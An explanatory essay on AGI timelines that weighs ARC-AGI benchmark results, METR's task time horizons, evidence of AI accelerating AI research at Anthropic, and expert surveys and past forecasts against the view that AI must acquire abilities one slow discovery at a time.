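If rebuilding the mind's mechanisms requires a separate, slow discovery for each missing ability, AI systems should gain abilities one at a time, with long waits in between. Dated results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, can test this prediction. The most useful benchmarks contain tasks that people could do and AI systems could not when the benchmark came out.

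### Puzzles chosen because AI failed at them

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of such benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public without training. Between two and ten people attempted each task, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

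The best AI systems scored in the low single figures when the benchmark launched. ARC Prize held a public contest that year, which drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the winner reached 24 per cent. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, had scored 37.6 per cent, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think. These scores are only loosely comparable with the contest results, because the contest entries had much less computing power and faced a different set of hidden tasks. Still, hundreds of teams had looked for methods suited to these puzzles, and models built for general use overtook them within a year of the benchmark's release.

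ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. According to notes by the blogger ddxgz, it consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, and they score better if they waste few moves. People can solve every game. The table gives scores on ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The earlier figures come from ddxgz and Noqta, a technology site.

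| 2026 | Model | Score on the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities together: exploring, modelling the game, setting goals, and planning. The score rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in about six months, which would be hard to explain if the rise had required four slow discoveries made one after another during that time.

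The abilities may still have improved gradually. Suppose that a level requires all four and that a model manages each with probability p, so it passes the level with probability p⁴. If p is 0.3, it passes fewer than one level in a hundred, but if p is 0.9, it passes about two in three. Steady improvement in each ability can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score, and a model can make a good deal of progress while its score stays near zero.

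### What a high score leaves open

Part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 came from the test settings. The standard harness keeps only the notes that a model writes between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that also kept the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. With this harness, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the standard harness.

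ARC Prize then began reporting a second score, from what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which allows such features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score there was 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra. With its extra reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

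Part of what the models lacked in the spring was working memory that the test conditions had taken away, so their low scores were not due entirely to missing mechanisms. People playing the games remember their unspoken thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other.

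On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people, even once the models could finish the games. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the order of its planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one for a maze and another for predicting where patrolling guards would go. Nobody supplied the notation or the programs, so a system can make new tools for itself while it works, at least in a game.

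The Standard run cost $26,098. It covered only some of the 135 games, so the average cost was more than $190 per game, compared with about $13 to pay a human player.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same result. A hidden set of games stops a developer from training on the answers, but not from making thousands of similar games and training on those. If a developer did this, a high score would show skill at that type of game, and only a quite different test would show whether the model had learned to explore in general.

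### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has a measure that applies to many kinds of software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50 per cent time horizon. The researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, its chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

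P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the horizon and k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of eight hours, with k = 1, succeeds at 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. For a 99 per cent success rate, the tasks have to be under five minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent mistakes on short jobs, and it does not mean that anyone could leave the model alone for a working day.

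The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and faster after 2024. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) in the table METR (2026) published in January, and roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If the horizon doubled every four months from then, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about August 2028.

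That extrapolation goes far beyond what anyone has measured. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Most of its tasks were much shorter than that, so once a model solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a few results from the longest tasks.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the progress before 2025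 less impressive than it looked. More recent gains are less affected, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises with time roughly as METR had assumed.

Programming is also a favourable case for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than for programming, although they were growing too. The time horizon for self-driving grew more slowly.

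### Abilities that have moved less

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

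A plausible reason is that errors in such work are hard to measure, a difficulty that also limits Sutton's bitter lesson. For example, it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. If this explanation is right, the abilities that arrive late are the ones that are hard to grade, whether or not they depend on many mechanisms in the brain. A good way to grade judgment could then make several of these abilities arrive sooner.

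Having AI research judged by people who know the problem is a stricter test than a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the two papers read the agents' results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit METR's finding that carrying out a plan is now easier for AI than judging what is worth doing.

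AI also does worse on long computer tasks in real workplaces than on benchmarks. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted between four and eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that METR's measure and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He writes that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

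Naam is right that real work is better evidence and that test designers favour tasks with clear answers. But his data also have a selection effect, because employees tend to give a better model harder jobs. Its success rate on jobs of a given length can therefore stay flat while its ability improves.

General-purpose robots are further behind. At the end of 2025, the winning team in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 long household tasks for a simulated robot in a simulated house, scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. Real robots did better on a few practised jobs. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that learning from its own experience had roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. Both results are about a year old. Even so, a robot that needs many hours of practice at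 each chore fits the picture of abilities arriving one at a time better than a language model does. Most definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive work exclude such robots.

### AI that speeds up AI research

How soon the remaining gaps close depends heavily on whether research effort keeps growing, and AI systems now supply some of that effort. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

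Since late 2026, it has been harder to argue that such figures have not shown up as faster progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside the company, published on 5 November. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

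Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could still fit with a doubling, because if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time.

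The finding has other weaknesses. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's statement that it saw no bottleneck large enough to stop further acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real and dangerous, but he accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump in the spring. Epoch AI's index of public models supports that reading. Its top score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the earlier trend.

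So one company has probably had a year of faster progress, and nobody knows whether it will last or spread. Whether it lasts matters a great deal. In the earlier illustration, with 1,000 independent mechanisms and effort growing at 30 per cent a year, starting with twice the effort shortens the work from 11 years to nine. If effort instead doubled every year, the work would take about six years.

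### Forecasters who reason from missing parts

The economist Robin Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He expects it to take this long because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that innovation in most fields comes from many small improvements and an occasional larger one. He argued that engineers could not yet match even an insect, because an insect reliably solves many small, messy problems.

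He arrived at his date by asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

Hanson then argues that needing many steps rules out an early surprise. If AGI is 200 years away on average and needs a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is 1 in 200 each year and nearly 10 per cent within 20 years. If it instead needs 100 successive steps, each taking two years on average, the fast and slow steps largely cancel out, so the total has a standard deviation of only 20 years and finishing within 20 years is practically impossible.

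This is a better argument than pointing to the brain's complexity, because it explains why many small steps would make a late date more certain. But it needs a reliable estimate of the average, and Hanson's estimate assumes that progress continues at its old pace. Growing effort could greatly shorten the work. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly affected a system's performance could change his view. The transformer may be such an example, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it accounts for most of the savings in computation over a decade.

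Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving, also reasons from missing abilities but expects AGI much sooner. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AGI, which he defined as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, was about a decade away. The missing abilities he listed included continual learning, better use of computers, and handling more than text. He also described a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. He recalled that his team at Tesla got through two or three of these steps in five years.

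Karpathy's 2025 estimate of a decade gives a date of 2035, well before the mid-2040s, although people often quote him as a sceptic, and he was one compared with the heads of AI companies. He described his figure as an intuition from about 15 years in the field, so it deserves less weight than a calculation would, but hardly less than anyone else's intuition.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, a view he repeated in September 2026. His alternative design, from 2022, has six modules. The most important is a world model, which predicts the results of the system's possible actions. Engineers would train most of these modules, so LeCun's list of parts is short and does not require anybody to catalogue the brain. In 2024 he said it would take years, if not a decade, to make everything in such a design work. He disagrees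 with the optimists mainly about the method. If he is right, extrapolating from language models is a mistake, even if AGI comes fairly soon.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects relatively fast progress. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over a leading company's coding in 2027 and then speeds up research. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group extrapolates task lengths and models how far automated research speeds itself up, rather than counting missing mechanisms. Its dates therefore depend especially heavily on METR's measure, which has been questioned, and on future research effort. Automated coding is also a much narrower achievement than AGI, and getting from one to the other depends on research judgment, where current models are weak.

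### Surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the one-half chance that a median date implies gives a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. This estimate is rough because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

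AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that science continued without major disruption. But the 50 per cent date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Hanson had complained about a similar inconsistency in earlier surveys. This inconsistency is a good reason not to treat any one median as the considered view of the field.

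Respondents to these surveys gave dates and probabilities. They did not estimate how many mechanisms AI still lacks or how long each would take to supply, so a median in the late 2040s does not show that they accept the argument from many mechanisms. In a more relevant 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They evidently think something is missing, but the result does not show whether they think it is one idea or many.

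### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early optimists were wrong about how soon AI would arrive. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Both had thought more carefully than almost anyone about how a mind might be built from parts, and Minsky's belief that a mind needs many mechanisms did not make him cautious about dates.

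More recently, the larger errors about specific abilities have often come from expecting them too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median superforecaster said 2.3 per cent and the median AI expert said 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. LeCun said in 2022 that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were correctly answering questions about such situations within about a year.

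Forecasters who expected fast progress have a mixed record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still need them. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated much of the rise of chatbots, but when his group graded the early part of *AI 2027*, it found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. METR's November report then surprised people by showing faster progress than they had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

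Forecasters have done worst when they moved from predicting a single ability to predicting a whole job. AI solved Olympiad problems and ARC puzzles sooner than most of them expected, while radiology and driving took longer. An AGI forecast is about whole jobs, so rapid progress on benchmarks justifies less confidence in an early date than it seems to. Hanson's forecast cannot be proven wrong for many decades, but his 2019 judgment that the current boom looked like earlier ones now looks wrong.
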